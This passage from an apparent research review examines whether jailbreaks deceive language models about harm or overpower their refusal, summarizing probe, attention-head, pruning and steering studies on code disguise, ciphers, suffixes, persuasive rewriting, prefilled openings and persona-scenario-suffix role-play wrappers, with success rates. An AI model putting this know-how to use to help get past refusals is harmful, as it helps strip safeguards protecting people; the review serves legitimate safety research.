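*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, also supports *HARC*'s result on code-based attacks, though less directly than it first appears to. It tested seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models, using probes trained to separate harmful from safe prompts. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified prompts as safe in every layer when the attack disguised the request as code, encrypted it or nested it inside fictional scenes. The most likely next words in the model's later layers were also affirmative or task-related, with no sign of a refusal.

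He and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks deceive the model about harm, but their probes were probably measuring whether the model was about to refuse. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group by whether the model refuses them. When He and colleagues translated the directions of two of their three probes into words, they got "Sure" and "certain" at one end and "cannot" and "Sorry" at the other. Their results show that disguise prevents the refusal signal from forming. *HARC* is the main evidence here that the harm signal is missing too.

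Even *HARC*'s low harm score has another possible explanation. *HARC* computed its harmfulness direction from plain-language requests, and a model might represent harm differently when it reads code. The paper proposes including disguised requests when computing the direction. Until someone does so, a score near zero shows only that the model didn't represent the harm as it does in plain-language requests.

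Optimized suffixes look different. *HARC* didn't measure them because Arditi and colleagues already had. Chowdhury and colleagues summarize that work as showing that suffixes suppress the refusal direction and redirect attention in the parts of the model that contribute to it. In one of He and colleagues' examples from Llama-2-7B, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the five most likely next words, with "Sure" well ahead in the last few layers. The component they most associated with refusal was as active as on plain harmful requests, while the one they associated with agreement was almost as active as on harmless requests. This suggests that the push to comply outweighed the harm.

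That pattern varied between models. Under the suffix attack, the refusal component's activity was 100% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama-2-7B, 85% in Llama-2-13B and 73% in Vicuna 13B. These figures don't measure harm separately from refusal. Ball and colleagues tried to measure harm separately and found a lower score with suffixes, so the evidence that suffixes overpower the model is only moderately good.

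### Why do studies disagree about persuasive rewriting?

The best evidence that models still detect harm in persuasive jailbreaks comes from Latent Guard, a detector built by Zhao and colleagues. It classifies a request by whether the model's activation at the last instruction token is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. They tested it on suffix, persuasion and template prompts that had already jailbroken the model, and compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe text.

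Zhao and colleagues report that Latent Guard performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 or better across the attacks. The gap was largest for persuasion prompts. On Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Qwen2 had complied with all of these prompts, so it apparently represented about three quarters of them as harmful and answered anyway. It seems to have been overpowered in those cases and may have been deceived in the rest.

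A detector that labelled everything harmful would score 100% on this test, so the 75% means little without evidence that Latent Guard can also recognize harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues give some in their slides, where they report that it did particularly well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

Zhao and colleagues claim only that "certain" jailbreaks leave the model's recognition of harm intact. Kumar and Ahuja cite a higher figure from Zou and colleagues (2023), who found that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues point out that the 2023 analysis covered one model and two types of jailbreak.

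On Llama-3.1-8B, *HARC* found the opposite for rewriting: the harm score fell below that of harmless requests. Several differences could explain this.

**Prompts.** *HARC* measured an attack in which a second model repeatedly revises the request, while Zhao and colleagues used prompts based on persuasion techniques. *HARC* also tested a persuasion attack, but measured only how often it succeeded.

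**Token position.** He and colleagues tested the same revision attack as *HARC*, and it read as harmful in the last layers of Llama-2-7B. The two studies agree despite the apparent contradiction, because He and colleagues measured at the end of the prompt, where *HARC* also found an active refusal signal.

**Model.** Qwen models may recognize harm in rewritten requests better than Llama models do. *HARC*'s scores for rewriting on Qwen-2.5 were moderate to high, and the 75% for Latent Guard comes from Qwen2. This explanation is the most promising, although the contradictory statement in *HARC*'s appendix counts against it.

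Zhao and colleagues averaged over middle layers, while *HARC*'s main result comes from a late layer. This difference probably matters less, because the rewritten prompts scored negative in nearly all of Llama's layers.

*HARC*'s harmless examples were ordinary chats, which differ from blunt harmful requests in style as well as content. A long, polite rewrite of a harmful request may therefore score as harmless because of its style. The rewrites scored as *more* harmless than ordinary chats, which strengthens this suspicion because nothing about their content would justify that score.

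The rewrite may also change the request itself. Suppose someone turns a request for a fraudulent bank message into a question about how such messages persuade people. The new question is less harmful, and a model that treats it as less harmful is reading it correctly. If the model only describes common tricks, a lenient judge may have counted a harmless answer as a successful attack. If the answer includes a message ready to send, the model has produced something harmful that the request didn't clearly ask for. Llama Guard 3's score of 17.8% is as consistent with a changed request as with a clever disguise, because a separate classifier also detected little harm in the rewritten text.

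A better experiment would run the same rewrites through several models, measure at both token positions and build the harmfulness direction from matched requests. People who hadn't seen the original requests should also rate how harmful each rewrite is. Without those ratings, a low harm score could come from either a deceived model or one that read the request correctly.

### How far do these results carry?

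Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, many of them several years old. Researchers need access to activations, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't give to outsiders. Whether a model is deceived or overpowered could depend on its size, especially for disguised requests. The code-based attack worked on 68.8% of requests to the untrained Llama-3.1-70B, about twice the rate for the 8B model, and *HARC* suggests that larger models comply more because they understand adversarial prompts better. A larger model that decodes a disguised request more easily might also recognize its harm more easily, so the same request might overpower it but deceive a smaller model.

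Even small models trained on the same data can be vulnerable to different jailbreaks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 one-billion-parameter models the same safety training. They varied the pretraining data and the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the data. They correlated how often each pair of models answered the same jailbreak prompts. Models from a single pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. A new run on the same data lowered it to 0.811, and also changing the data lowered it slightly further, to 0.779. The most effective of 91 attack templates stayed the most effective after a new pretraining run in only 27% of pairs.

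Chang and colleagues measured behaviour, not harm recognition, and a correlation of 0.811 still means that the models had a lot in common. But most interpretability studies examine one checkpoint per model, so chance differences in pretraining could explain some of the disagreement between studies. The ratings below are for small open models and take this possibility into account.

| Class | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal before answering | Harm signal while writing | Diagnosis favoured | Strength of evidence |
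|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona instructions | High on Llama-3.1 and fairly high on Qwen-2.5; lower in most older models | Suppressed on Llama-3.1; less clearly on Qwen-2.5 | High | Overpowered | Moderate |
| Persuasive rewriting | Very low on Llama-3.1; mostly high on Qwen models | Active in *HARC*; low overall in Zhao and colleagues' jailbreaks | High | Deceived at first on Llama-3.1; overpowered on Qwen | Weak, because studies conflict and some rewrites may change the request |
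| Disguised or encoded requests | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Moderate at most | Deceived, at least until the answer begins | Moderate |
| Optimized suffixes | Lower in older models, but poorly separated from refusal | Suppressed in some measurements, outweighed in others | Not measured in these studies | Overpowered | Weak to moderate |

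## What overrides refusal when the harm has been registered?

When persona instructions, or persuasive rewriting on some models, get a model to comply with a harmful request, its internal harm signal stays strong. The signal may fail to produce a refusal because another process in the model actively competes with it, because the model's ordinary tendency to continue the text outweighs it, or because safety training never connected it to refusal.

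### Two hypotheses from 2023

Wei and colleagues used the term "competing objectives" for a conflict between a model's safety training and its other training. They illustrated it with a harmful request that also tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable opening. They reasoned that the model uses the opening because training penalizes it for refusing harmless instructions, and then continues because refusals rarely follow agreeable openings in the text it learned from. When they replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

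Competing objectives resemble the overpowered case because the prompt doesn't hide the harm, and the model complies for reasons that have little to do with how harmful the request is. Wei and colleagues expected larger models to have the same problem, since it comes from what developers train for rather than from a lack of ability.

"Mismatched generalization", where safety training never covered that kind of input, is often closer to the deceived case. For example, a large model can learn common encodings from the web and answer an encoded request without registering any harm. But the match isn't exact, because a model may also recognize the harm and never have learned to refuse in that format, a possibility that Ball and colleagues raised.

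The encoding attack also worked better when the model had to encode its answer. Wei and colleagues inferred that whether a model refuses depends partly on what it has already written of its answer. A model may therefore miss the harm in a request but still detect it while writing the answer.

### A contest between attention heads

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for competing objectives inside two models with about 7 billion parameters each. They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. A model of this size has roughly a thousand attention heads.

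The attack moves a phrase that invites continuation to a different place in the prompt without changing the wording. The researchers identified the attention heads that mattered most to the attack and silenced them one at a time. They called a head a "safety head" if silencing it made the attack succeed more often, and a "continuation head" if silencing it made the attack succeed less often. They then multiplied the activations of three heads of each kind by five in Llama-2-7B. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

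| Set of harmful requests | No change | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a model being overpowered, with two active processes pushing in opposite directions. The table alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by their effect on the attack. A comparison with random heads is better evidence. Steering with both kinds of identified head together cut the attack's success on MaliciousInstruct from 58% to 10%, while the same procedure with random heads cut it only to 53%. The researchers also limited answers to 32 tokens, so they measured whether the model began to comply more than how harmful the full answer would have been.

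They also tested the safety heads on the reply inversion task, in which the model must answer "yes" if a request is harmful. In Llama-2-7B, silencing these heads cut the share of harmful requests that the model identified from 89% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, silencing them changed nothing, but amplifying them fivefold cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, apparently because the model started refusing instead of answering the question. The safety heads therefore seem to support harm recognition in Llama and refusal in Qwen. An attack that weakens them might reduce harm recognition in Llama but leave it intact in Qwen.

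### Attacks silence some heads and leave others active

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, examined a wider range of attacks on Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and measured how much each earlier attention head contributed to it. They then compared plain harmful requests that the model refused with jailbroken versions that it answered. About 10,000 attack samples yielded only 176 such pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

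In Llama-3-8B, the attacks suppressed 21 heads, most of them in the first four layers. Another 17 heads, mainly in the middle layers, became more active than on the plain request, and 80 stayed about the same. Yin and colleagues then split each head's activity according to the words that caused it. Both the suppressed and the more active heads responded similarly to the words of the harmful request, but the words of the attack template lowered activity in the suppressed heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised it in the more active heads by about as much.

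Yin and colleagues tested whether suppression causes compliance by removing the attack and pushing some of the suppressed heads away from refusal while the model processed plain harmful requests. Pushing eight heads raised compliance from about zero to 95% in Llama-3-8B and 82% in Llama-2-7B. Pushing 21 random heads in Llama-3-8B raised it to only 4%. Suppressing a few early heads is therefore enough to make these models comply with most harmful requests, though they don't claim that real attacks work only this way.

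The evidence that the other heads keep carrying harm information is weaker. Suppressing them during an attack reduced activity in the middle layers by only 14% in Llama-3-8B and 18% in Llama-2-7B, so other components must sustain much of the signal. Yin and colleagues also measured the heads against the refusal direction, not a separate harmfulness direction. And because the template's own words activate these heads, they may be responding more to suspicious phrasing than to the harm in the request. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would help distinguish the two.

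A detector built from a broader set of activations that separate harmful from harmless requests scored 0.98 at detecting harm on one set of attacks, where 1 is perfect. Gemma-2B's own refusals, treated as a detector, scored 0.27 on the same attacks. The information needed to detect the harm was therefore available in the model, whether or not the model used it.

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why some attacks leave part of the signal intact. They copied activations from a dangerous request into a matched harmless one, at one token and a few layers at a time, and recorded where this made the model refuse. Across 40 pairs, copying worked best in the middle layers at the tokens just after the dangerous word, and the effect faded towards the end of the prompt.

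A token's activation can't depend on later tokens, so an optimized suffix placed after the request can't alter the activations where refusal starts to form, only later ones. This may explain why Ball and colleagues found a lower harm score with suffixes, since they measured it at the last token of the instruction, after the suffix. The model could have registered the harm earlier, even if little of the signal remained by the point where the answer begins.

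### When someone else supplies the opening words

Alex Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tests an attack that supplies the first words of the answer. Under this attack, too, the model still registers the request as harmful. Kwon trained a probe to score requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). In four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, the attack cut refusals to 5% or less, but the harmful requests that the models answered still scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on average.

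Kwon then tried to bring refusal back in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in its normal refusals, subtracted the average from early in its answers under attack, and added the difference to the activations as the model answered new attacks. Refusals rose from almost zero to 74%, while a random vector of the same size restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only six percentage points. The same procedure restored 69% of refusals in Phi-3-mini, a model from a different family.

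Adding the harmfulness direction alone was less effective, restoring 42% of refusals on new requests, compared with 13% for random vectors. Adding it over the first half of the answer worked as well as adding it throughout, but over the second half it restored only 6%, even at double strength.

These results might suggest that the attack suppresses a refusal that would return without it. To test this, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the supplied words. In the chat model, the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Removing the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect.

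Kwon repeated the experiment on the base model, the version before any safety training. This model has no trained refusal for an attack to suppress, but the intervention also reduced its harmful content, from 64% to 25%. The supplied words therefore seem to keep the answer going mainly through ordinary text continuation, not by specifically overriding safety. Safety training did have a small effect of its own. When the intervention made the harmful continuation less likely, about eight times as much of the freed probability went to refusal words in the chat model as in the base model.

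In the contest Deng and colleagues describe, then, the continuation heads may be doing what they would do in any text, while safety training adds an opposing pull that is sometimes too weak.

Kwon's main experiments used very small models and counted refusals by matching phrases, but a closer reading of one sample found harmful content in 45 of the 48 answers that weren't refusals. The base-model result also held at 7 billion parameters. In the chat model of that size, the attack was weaker, and cutting attention did not clearly restore refusal.

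### Writing harmful content depends on its own weights

Once refusal has failed, the model still has to produce the harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights this ability depends on. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay fixed while it answers. For each weight, the researchers estimated how much less likely a set of harmful answers would become if that weight were zero. They then set the weights with the largest estimated effect to zero, except any that mattered for ordinary tasks. This removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

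The pruned models produced much less harmful content under every type of jailbreak tested, even when the researchers had also disabled refusal. With refusal disabled, the pruned models often wrote incoherent text. Weights identified only from answers about malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

Pruning left the models largely able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and to explain what made a request harmful. The researchers had to bypass refusal to see this, because the pruned models tended to refuse even when asked only to judge or explain harm. Removing the weights behind refusal also left harmful generation intact. Recognizing harm, refusing and writing harmful content therefore depend on largely different weights.

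That makes an overpowered model plausible, since the ability to recognize harm can coexist with the ability to produce it. But the study tested whether the models can recognize harm, and a model with that ability may still fail to recognize it in a particular jailbreak. Orgad and colleagues also point out that the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model with only those weights doesn't work at all.

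As a side effect, the pruned models refused too many harmless requests, which suggests that some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal.

### A model that was deceived, then overpowered

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, follows both stages in a single answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. The researchers broke the model's activations into features that roughly correspond to concepts, traced which features led to each word of the answer, and switched some on or off to check their findings.

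The request hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked how to make one. The model wrote the name, gave some information about making the weapon, and then refused to continue.

The model worked out the letters of the weapon's name separately, and its activations did not combine them into the concept of the weapon before the word appeared, so writing the name does not show that the model had understood the request. Even after the word appeared, the two most relevant harm features reached only about 30% and 10% of their level on a plain version of the request. Features for *making* the weapon became active only after the model had restated the request in its own words.

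The researchers tested this explanation by switching on one of the "making" features where the model wrote the weapon's name. This could make the model refuse immediately. Switching on more general features for the weapon raised the chance of refusal to at most 6%. Before the restatement, the model had apparently identified the subject but had not connected it with a request for instructions.

After the restatement, the "making" features reached about 80% of their level on the plain request, but the chance of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. The model usually finished its sentence and refused at the start of the next. So it was deceived until it restated the request, then briefly overpowered by the pressure to complete a grammatical and consistent sentence. *HARC*'s finding that harm recognition returns during the answer fits this sequence.

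Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary results from the following month, describes a case where the same pull favoured refusal. With a weaker disguise, the model refused even a harmless question about how to detect the weapon. It wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create one, apparently because it had begun a refusal and completed it with something it would normally refuse. We would expect this from ordinary continuation, which favours whatever the model has started.

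Both analyses are based on a handful of prompts. The method also doesn't show how the model directs its attention, so it could not fully explain why the harm features stayed weak at first.

### Is "overpowered" the right word?

"Overpowered" suggests that something stronger overrode refusal, so the term doesn't fit cases where the harm signal never reaches the part of the model that would act on it.

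*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) studied that connection in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In each, Frank found a "gate", an attention head in a middle layer that helps turn detected content into a refusal. Later heads amplify the signal. The gate is only part of the mechanism. Phi-4-mini still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests with its gate disabled, but only 8 with ten heads disabled across several layers.

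Frank then encoded the requests with a simple cipher. At the gate's layer, the harm-related signal looked like that of harmless requests. In Phi-4-mini it rose above that level only in deeper layers, too late for the gate to use. When Frank copied the gate's activation from the plain request into the encoded one, an automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 attempts, up from none. The cipher seems to have prevented refusal by keeping the signal from the gate, since supplying it often restored refusal without weakening any opposing process.

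There are two reasons for caution. The same repair produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B, although the check had counted only nine refusals of the plain requests in that model. Frank also leaves open whether the late signal in Phi-4-mini represents the harm at all, since it might reflect the processing of a cipher, in which case the model was deceived rather than overpowered.

Researchers can distinguish a contest from a missing link by weakening the process suspected of outweighing refusal. If there is a contest, this should help restore refusal. If the link is missing, there is no competing process to weaken, and researchers have to supply the refusal signal themselves. By this test, the supplied-opening attack is partly a contest, because cutting attention to the opening restored some refusals. Adding the refusal state restored far more, so either the opening also acts by other routes or the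 pull towards refusal was weak to begin with.

"Overpowered" is accurate for Deng and colleagues' competing heads, and reasonable when ordinary continuation outweighs refusal, as long as it doesn't imply a special drive to do harm. "Disconnected" would better describe a missing link. The link might also weaken with distance in the context, which would fit Claude Mythos 5's tendency to follow a reminder about scope more often when the reminder was recent.

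The correction test can't distinguish an overpowered model from a disconnected one, because both would keep producing the harmful output. But the two need different repairs. Strengthening refusal could help an overpowered model, but it would do little for a disconnected one until the harm signal could reach the refusal mechanism.

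## Does a fictional frame make a model mistake a real request for fiction?

Suppose the model refuses a plain request for the fraudulent bank message but writes it when the user asks for it as part of a story. The story may have given the model a mistaken belief, that the message was only part of the fiction and no real customer would receive it. Or it may have changed the model's norms, so that the model still believed the message would work on a real customer but judged it by whether it suited the character. The story might also have weakened refusal directly, without changing the model's beliefs or norms.

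A model that mistakes a real request for fiction is deceived, and one whose refusal is weakened is overpowered or disconnected. A model whose norms have changed is harder to classify. It resembles an actor playing a thief, who isn't deceived but whose honesty hasn't been overpowered either. The model still counts as overpowered if it registers the harm, because the demands of the role outweigh refusal. It would be deceived only if a false claim led it to adopt those norms, such as a claim that its developer had suspended the usual rules.

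### Genuine fiction can still cause harm

Crime novels need convincing criminals, so a model that refused all dark fiction would be a poor writing assistant. Usually the plot only needs readers to believe that the crime worked. Someone who disguises a real request as fiction wants material that would also work outside the story. Chowdhury and colleagues used this distinction in their scoring, counting concrete help as harmful even if the model presented it as a simulation or wrote it in the third person.

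The bank message is a hard case because a convincing message in a novel can also be used outside it. The model could be right that the user is writing a novel and still produce something harmful. What matters is therefore whether the model wrongly believes that nobody could use the message.

Safety training still affects models when they write fiction. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models play characters across the moral spectrum. The models portrayed villains less faithfully than good characters, and struggled most with traits such as deceit and manipulation. So a model can be too cautious in a harmless story and still comply too readily with a harmful request inside one.

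### Taking role-play prompts apart

For each harmful request, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless one by hand with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They placed both inside the same role-play text, or "wrapper". The four wrappers were professional simulations and case studies, not stories. The researchers tested them on four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the set. With a wrapper, they refused at most 10% on average.

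Each wrapper had a persona that gave the model an identity, a scenario that placed the request in a situation, and a suffix after the request that gave the task, rules and output format. The researchers tested all eight combinations of these parts. The table averages the results for three of the models over both sets of requests and all four wrappers. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful help.

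| Parts included | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Suffix | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and suffix | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The effect of each part depended on which others were present. Adding the scenario to a plain request raised the rate of harmful help by about 5 percentage points, but adding it to a request that already had the suffix raised the rate by 39 points. Results were similar for all four models. The judge, itself a language model, marked 16% of the answers as uncertain. If all those uncertain labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario and the suffix would each still increase harmful help when added to the other, but the finding that they reinforce each other could reverse.

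The scenario alone had only a small effect, which is some evidence against the explanation that the model mistakenly believed nothing was at stake. If presenting a request as part of a simulated or historical situation were enough to create that belief, the scenario should have had a larger effect. But the suffix also contained simulation language, and a model might need both parts to be convinced.

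In a smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, researchers kept the simulation language and changed only whether the scenario asked the model to explain how to carry out an activity or to analyse it. Across 32 requests, the model refused every time when asked how to carry out the activity, but gave harmful help 53% to 81% of the time when asked for an analysis. Simulation language alone therefore did not make the model treat these requests as harmless. The difference seems to lie more in what the model considered acceptable, although it may also have judged an analysis to be less dangerous.

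### Harmfulness retention and refusal transfer

To find out what the wrappers changed inside the models, Chowdhury and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for harmful requests and for their harmless counterparts. Without the wrapper, this gives a reference contrast r, and with it, a contrast δ. They then measured how much of the reference contrast survived:

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

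A score of 1 means the wrapped contrast is as strong as the original along the original direction, and 0 means it has no component in that direction. The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Harmfulness retention is this score over the tokens of the request. Refusal transfer is the same score over the template tokens that introduce the model's answer, with r and δ recomputed at those tokens.

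Suppose again that an activation has only two numbers. At the request, the contrast is (4, 2) without the wrapper and (3, 2) with it, so harmfulness retention is (3 × 4 + 2 × 2) / (4² + 2²) = 16/20 = 0.8. Where the answer begins, the contrast is (2, 4) without the wrapper and (1, 0) with it, so refusal transfer is (1 × 2 + 0 × 4) / (2² + 4²) = 2/20 = 0.1. Refusal transfer is low because the wrapper shortens the contrast to 22% of its original length and also changes its direction, so its cosine similarity with the original is only 0.45. The product of 0.22 and 0.45 is about 0.1.

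The real results were close to these numbers. The model refused every request in the table when it had no wrapper. The table separates the requests it answered once they were wrapped from those it still refused. The scores average the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Model | Requests | Harmfulness retention: answered | Harmfulness retention: still refused | Refusal transfer: answered | Refusal transfer: still refused |
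|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| | HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| | HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| | HarmBench | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Harmfulness retention, measured where the model read the request, was high whether or not the model went on to refuse. Refusal transfer, measured where its answer began, was low in both groups, but between 1.6 and 3.2 times as high when the model still refused. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests therefore survived as the model read the request but weakened by the start of its answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this weakening "safety-relay attenuation".

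Some wrappers left few refusals to compare, but the difference in refusal transfer remained when the researchers excluded the smallest groups. The fourth model, Qwen3-14B, stopped refusing under the wrappers, so it had no refusals to compare. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B with the one wrapper they tested on it. For requests that this larger model switched to answering harmfully, harmfulness retention was 0.74 and refusal transfer was 0.07. Refusal transfer was 0.17 for requests it still refused.

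### Restoring refusal with the role-play still in place

If the weakened contrast at the start of the answer helps to cause compliance, restoring it should make the model refuse again. Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing part, r − δ, to the activations at those tokens in one layer. At the best settings, Llama-3.1-8B refused every request under all four wrappers. Gemma-2-9B refused 76% to 100% of requests and Qwen2.5-7B refused 71% to 100%, depending on the wrapper and the set of requests. In Qwen3-14B, refusal rose by 99 percentage points with one wrapper but by 0.2 points with another. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers computed the directions from the same requests they tested and report the best of many settings.

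They chose the settings for a second intervention on one set of requests, then tested it unchanged on 258 others. The intervention left the scenario in the prompt but shifted the activations at the start of the answer towards their average without the scenario. When the wrapper had no persona, harmful help fell by 55 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 72 in Gemma-2-9B, 37 in Qwen2.5-7B and 13 in Qwen3-14B. With a persona, the reduction was only 14 points in Llama and disappeared in Qwen3, but was still 68 points in Gemma. So the intervention's effect also depended on the other parts of the wrapper.

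The edit also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. It therefore did more to restore refusal in general than to restore a response to harm.

A narrower edit to Llama replaced the outputs of three attention heads with their outputs from the same prompt without the scenario. This cut harmful help by 56 points and increased refusal of harmless requests by only 0.4 points. But the small increase in refusals doesn't show that the edit preserved useful answers, because under the role-play only 14% of answers to harmless requests were useful even before the edit, and 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The judge also labelled 31% of the answers to harmless requests as harmful. Perhaps the model was giving what the role-play seemed to call for, though the researchers could not rule out errors by the judge.

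These interventions show that the model's state just before it answers controls whether it refuses. The results fit weakened refusal well, but they don't rule out a mistaken belief, because replacing activations with ones computed without the scenario also removes whatever the scenario had led the model to believe.

### What the surviving contrast leaves open

High harmfulness retention shows that the model still separated harmful requests from harmless ones during role-play, so the wrapper had not disguised the request. It doesn't show that the model took the harm to be real. Someone reading a crime novel can tell a poisoning from an ordinary meal while knowing that both are fictional. A model that treated the harm as part of the story would also separate the two kinds of request, and that separation might then weaken before the answer because fictional harm gave it no reason to refuse.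 All three explanations are compatible with the scores.

Part of the result was also unavoidable, because the suffix comes after the request and so could not change the contrast there. The persona and the opening of the scenario come before the request, so their effects are a more informative test.

In the Llama and Qwen comparisons, the plain requests came with a short standard system prompt and the wrapped ones didn't, so the wrapper may not account for the whole change. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system prompt in either condition.

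To test for a mistaken belief, researchers would need to compare harms the model takes to be real with harms it takes to be fictional. Chowdhury and colleagues compared only harmful cases with harmless ones.

### Does role-play change what a model represents as true?

Studies of truth probes, which researchers train to separate true statements from false ones, bear more directly on what a model believes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained one on Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed scripted conversations as though the model had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

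The probe still scored answers to general science questions correctly after these conversations, but on the topic of the conversation, it came to score false answers as more factual than true ones. The scores changed much less when the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story at the user's request. A story about a civilization inside the sun had almost no effect. In a scripted debate in which the model played both sides, the scores switched back and forth with the side it was playing. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was adapting to a role and had not changed its beliefs in any deeper sense.

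Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found even less change. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas, such as Charles Darwin, and used a probe to score false claims that each persona would have believed. Prompting alone made the model identify as the persona in every test but barely changed the claims' scores. Fine-tuning the model on 300 in-character answers moved the scores only 5% of the way from the average for false statements to the average for true ones.

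They also had the fine-tuned model assert such claims and then challenged it. It defended them only 14% of the time, and often backed down while staying in character. For comparison, they trained a model on bad medical advice, which makes models misbehave much more broadly. The false claims most affected by that training moved 28% of the distance, and that model defended 56% of the false claims they tested. So these methods can detect a deeper change, but ordinary role-play produced little change of that kind.

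It isn't clear why the two studies differ. A probe may sometimes follow what the model is about to output instead of what it represents as true. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of models rewarded for lying in a game, probes trained on honest answers still identified the truth in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones. But this explanation fits Lampinen and colleagues' results poorly, because their scores flipped as soon as the probe became reliable, about a third of the way through the model. The type of claim may matter more, since a model probably has firmer knowledge of settled science and history than of whether it is conscious. Irrelevant context can also move probe scores, and *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that its effect was sizeable.

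Neither study suggests that an openly fictional frame replaces a model's general beliefs about the world. But a jailbroken model's mistake would be about its own situation, which these probes don't measure. A model could know how bank fraud works and still believe that nobody would send the message it is writing. The evidence against such a mistake is therefore indirect.

A related belief is that the request is a test. Unexpectedly, reasoning models that write that they are being tested tend to refuse more. But in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found that in one model the neurons behind such remarks also affect refusal directly.

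### Can a model play the part but keep its norms?

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how close a model's activations are to those of its usual assistant character. A prompt that cast Qwen 3 32B as an information broker involved in insider trading moved its activations far from that character, and the model gave harmful information. When the researchers limited how far the activations could move from the assistant character, the model still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

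At least in this example, the model can therefore accept a role without adopting its norms. The fiction was the same in both cases, so the model did not have to leave the story to refuse. This fits well with the explanation that the model's norms changed, but it also fits the explanation that its refusal weakened, since keeping the activations near the assistant character might strengthen refusal without affecting the model's norms.

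Lampinen and colleagues found a more direct sign that norms can change with context. When they told Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the reverse of its real answers, a direction that had separated ethical from unethical answers reversed. They suspected that this direction had all along tracked which answer the model treated as correct in context, rather than ethics itself. If so, it would be a useful measure of changed norms, and researchers could check whether it also reverses in role-play jailbreaks.

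Weakened refusal has the most direct support of the three explanations, because intervening at the start of the answer restored refusal. Changed norms are plausible and may be part of how refusal weakens. A mistaken belief has the least support, but none of these studies tested for it directly.

### Correcting the fiction

A model's written reasoning wouldn't be enough to show whether it mistook a real request for fiction, because a model that understands the harm can still use the fiction as an excuse. *Self-Jailbreaking* lists this as one rationalization. Chowdhury and colleagues also cite a study in which models acknowledged the risk during role-play and complied anyway. A correction test would be more informative.

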